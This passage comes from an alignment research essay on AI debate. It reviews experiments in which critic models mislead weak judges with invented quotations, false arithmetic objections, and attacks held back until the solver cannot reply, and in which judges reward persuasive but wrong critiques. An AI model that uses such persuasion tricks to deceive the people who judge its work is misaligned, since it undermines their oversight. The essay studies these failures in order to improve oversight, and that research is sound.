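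This weakens one of Demski's reasons for hope, that a debater tries only a tiny fraction of the possible sentences during training. If a debater finds one trick that works on every topic, it doesn't need to search for a new lie each time. But the evidence is indirect, because it concerns Alice's solutions and not replies to an opponent.

### Honest answers from dishonest debates

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems. The solver's accuracy also rose during training in that experiment, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

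A solver can become more accurate while the judge becomes less fair, because the solver's incentive depends on the difference between how often the judge rejects wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. Suppose the judge at first rejects 90 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of right ones. A right answer then wins 70 percentage points more often than a wrong one. The critic then gets better at attacking everything, until the judge rejects 95 percent of wrong answers and 80 percent of right ones. Most honest solvers now lose, but a right answer still wins 15 points more often than a wrong one. Training still favours right answers, though it takes about 18 times as many debates to detect the difference.

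Kenton and colleagues observed something similar when they weakened the judge and told both players to mislead it. Alice was to hide an error in each solution, and Bob was to argue for the wrong verdict. At first Alice obeyed, though sometimes carelessly, as when she wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problem. Bob kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge still believed him. Alice nevertheless reached roughly the same peak accuracy as without these instructions. The researchers call this a relatively mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive through training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

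An honest Alice and a dishonest Bob may be good enough for a developer who needs only the opening answer. The result is less encouraging for Demski's hope that honesty would spread from opening statements to first replies and then to later ones. Bob's replies didn't become more honest even as Alice's openings became more accurate. In most of these debates, Alice had no chance to answer him, so the rules gave him little reason to change.

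Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two experiments mainly to how much the models had left to learn. In the concurrent experiment, the model could already solve and assess most of the problems before training, and the researchers weakened it by limiting how long it could reason. The DeepMind model still had to learn to solve the problems and criticise solutions. This explanation is plausible because a critic that already knows the mathematics can still improve at persuasion.

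The incentives alone can't explain the contrast, because in both experiments the critic gained whenever the judge rejected a solution. In the main DeepMind runs, the critic also spoke last. Speech length may have mattered, since a speech in the concurrent experiment could run to 768 tokens (word fragments), or several hundred words, which is several times Bob's limit. The judges and datasets also differed, and the published curves from the concurrent experiment came from a single random seed, so nobody can yet say which difference was decisive.

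### Rebuttals and the last word

In some runs, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. Bob then relied on bold lies, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. The judge often believed him.

With a rebuttal from Alice, the judge's verdicts followed the truth more closely, and her accuracy nearly matched what she achieved in two-turn debates before the standard judge. In one debate, Bob named no error in Alice's calculus but urged the judge to look at it carefully. Alice explained why her derivative was right, and the judge sided with her. Preliminary runs with the standard judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

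These results suggest that one honest reply can defeat a crude lie even when the judge is weak. An invented quotation is easy to refute, though, because the real text is in the transcript. Bob's critiques also changed little when Alice could answer them, so the prospect of exposure didn't make him more honest. Because the debate ended after her rebuttal, he never had to come up with a second lie.

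Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training signal, found that rebuttals can also help the wrong side. Giving the solver a final rebuttal made it more accurate on programming problems and visual puzzles. On mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets software check them, the rebuttal lowered the solver's accuracy and raised its chance of winning, more so when its solution was wrong.

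Adding turns doesn't guarantee an honest player a chance to answer, either. A longer version of the concurrent mathematics experiment gave the critic two speeches, with the solver's rebuttal in between. The critic learned to say in its first speech that the solution appeared correct, then attack it in its second, when the solver could no longer reply. If the debate might stop after any turn, as in Demski's game, a critic that waited would risk losing before it had attacked.

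If draws were allowed, a beaten critic could accept one instead of bluffing. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debates with draws did about as well as training without a critic, or worse. The result is discouraging, but it doesn't rule out every kind of draw, because the players' incentives depend on how much a draw is worth.

### Whether the critic has to be trained

Arcadia Alignment used best-of-*n* selection to imitate the effect of training. A model writes several responses, and the researchers keep the one the judge scores highest. This favours the same kind of response that training would favour, without changing the model. The group used 28 problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater in the main experiments. For each problem, the model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model estimated the probability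 that each solution was right.

On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding an ordinary critique removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques made no measurable difference to the solver's accuracy on average, and the estimates were too noisy to show whether optimising the critic helps, hurts or does nothing.

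The instructions did not allow critics to concede, so every correct solution faced a false or irrelevant objection. The critiques still helped the judge rank correct solutions above incorrect ones on the programming problems and Lean proofs, which supports the difficulty assumption for the first reply. Searching through more critiques should raise both *r* and *d*, which may explain why it did little to improve the solver's overall accuracy.

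One example shows why a judge's verdict isn't enough to tell whether a reply was honest. A program was supposed to calculate the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point of a branching network. For a centre with two neighbours, the program's formula gives 6. One critique also calculated 6 and reported that the formula was right in this case, and the judge gave the solution a 59 percent chance of being correct. Another critique calculated 4 and declared the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment describes the second critique as a successful counterexample.

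The right answer is 5. The walker takes one step to reach a neighbour, one to return and three more on average to reach the other neighbour. The formula is wrong, but the calculation that convinced the judge was also wrong. A count of verdicts would credit this critique to *d*, although its central claim is false. Selection favours whatever persuades the judge, and a critic that wins with bad arithmetic when the program is wrong could also use it against a correct program.

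The evidence also conflicts on whether a fixed critic is enough. Kenton and colleagues report that, in preliminary runs, training with a fixed critic worked no better than training with no critic, and they conclude that Bob has to train alongside Alice. A solver in training can build up a trick that works on all problems, and a fixed critic won't adapt to it. Best-of-*n* selection can't build up such a trick because it picks responses separately for each problem. The training result is therefore more relevant to long training runs, even though it is preliminary.

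A much simpler game shows what happens as the players approach perfection. In 2018 Irving and colleagues had players reveal a few pixels of an image to a judge who had to identify it. In a 2026 version, the judge sees 4 of the image's 36 squares, and the players can search through all possible moves. When a single player chose the squares, its answers became less accurate as it searched harder for evidence that would sway the judge. Accuracy fell by between 3.1 and 22.8 percent, depending on the set of images. When an opponent chose some of the squares, accuracy stayed roughly level. This resembles what happened to Alice with and without Bob.

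The opponent mostly prevented harm, since debate never did more than 2.9 percent better than a single player who made no effort to select persuasive squares. When the researchers trained the judge on the evidence that each game produced, the single player's advantage returned for handwritten digits. The judge identified 95.8 percent of them after seeing a single player's squares, 92.3 percent after a two-turn debate and 85.2 percent after a four-turn debate. These figures come from a version in which the opponent only attacked the first player's answer and the judge saw squares but no claims. Both debates revealed four squares, so the extra turns added no evidence.

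Players in this game can't lie about a square, so they can mislead only by choosing true details, like the debater in the detective story who draws attention to the colonel's large pockets. The game therefore tests one kind of dishonest defeater, but not a player's ability to keep inventing new claims.

### Training the prover and the estimator

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested whether training could produce good strategies for prover-estimator debate, in which Alice breaks her answer into parts and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true. They used questions about long passages. They started with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, then tried models with three and eight billion parameters. The main run lasted about 100 rounds. Bob's model trained in every round and Alice's in every fifth, so Alice's model had only about 20 updates.

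Neither player learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and Alice's model hardly changed from its original version. Her average reward was usually negative. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, her sub-claims drifted from the claims they were meant to support. Bob gave probabilities close to 50 percent at every level, even though he could read the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not just a consequence of small models. They argue that ordinary training may be unable to find an equilibrium with good incentives. That concern is reasonable, but their experiment can't establish it, because the prover barely changed and we can't tell where its incentives would have led. They acknowledge that they used shallow debates and had no direct measure of obfuscation, and that the setup failed to learn even when nobody was trying to hide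 a flaw.

Bob also had more help in the experiment than he could expect in practice. Stronger AI models labelled the sub-claims as true or false, and Bob learned directly from those labels. He still struggled, which suggests that a model needs to be fairly good at breaking down claims and estimating probabilities before it can learn to play the game. The experiment doesn't show that dishonesty beats honesty once both players have those skills.

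### What a test of long debates would measure

None of these experiments trained debaters in exchanges of more than a few turns. They show that honest openings can survive pressure from a critic, at least in mathematics, but not whether a liar runs out of replies.

A direct test would use statements the researchers know to be true or false and let the players continue until one concedes or fails to convince the judge. The judge would give an opinion after every reply, so the researchers could measure how often a player who has just convinced the judge does so again. They would measure this separately for honest and dishonest players, at several points in training. They would also have to check the replies for errors, because a correct verdict can rest on a false calculation.

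Three dishonest replies could be enough to show whether successful lies cluster on a few statements. Suppose 1,000 liars each attack a different true statement, 120 of them convince the judge with their first reply, and the honest player answers every lie. If each later lie has an independent 12 percent chance of convincing the judge, only about 2 liars will succeed three times in a row. But if there are many convincing lies about those 120 statements, all 120 liars could succeed three times in a row.

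The test should also separate the number of turns from the amount of text. Bob won almost every debate when he could write as much as he liked, so he might gain the same advantage from ten critiques of 100 words, though rebuttals from Alice between them might remove it. Researchers could compare one critique of 1,000 words with ten of 100 words, with and without Alice's rebuttals, using the same judge. An unpredictable stopping point would discourage players from saving their attacks for the last turn.

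The same experiment could compare scoring rules. If a player loses points whenever the opponent defeats its reply, as in Demski's game, Bob might start conceding again. The researchers would need to check whether he concedes only to right answers or also stays quiet about wrong ones because he could lose points to a dishonest rebuttal.

Running such debates with existing models would take fairly little compute. A thousand debates of 20 speeches each need 20,000 speeches, while Arcadia Alignment generated about 52,500 responses for a single problem because it explored so many branches. Training is harder. Kenton and colleagues train one randomly chosen turn at a time by sampling several versions of it and playing each to the end. Each turn gets about a third of the training examples in a three-turn debate, but would get only a twentieth in a 20-turn debate. A dishonest debater trained this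 way might run out of replies only because it had too little practice in the later turns, so the researchers would have to keep training until its replies in those turns stopped improving.
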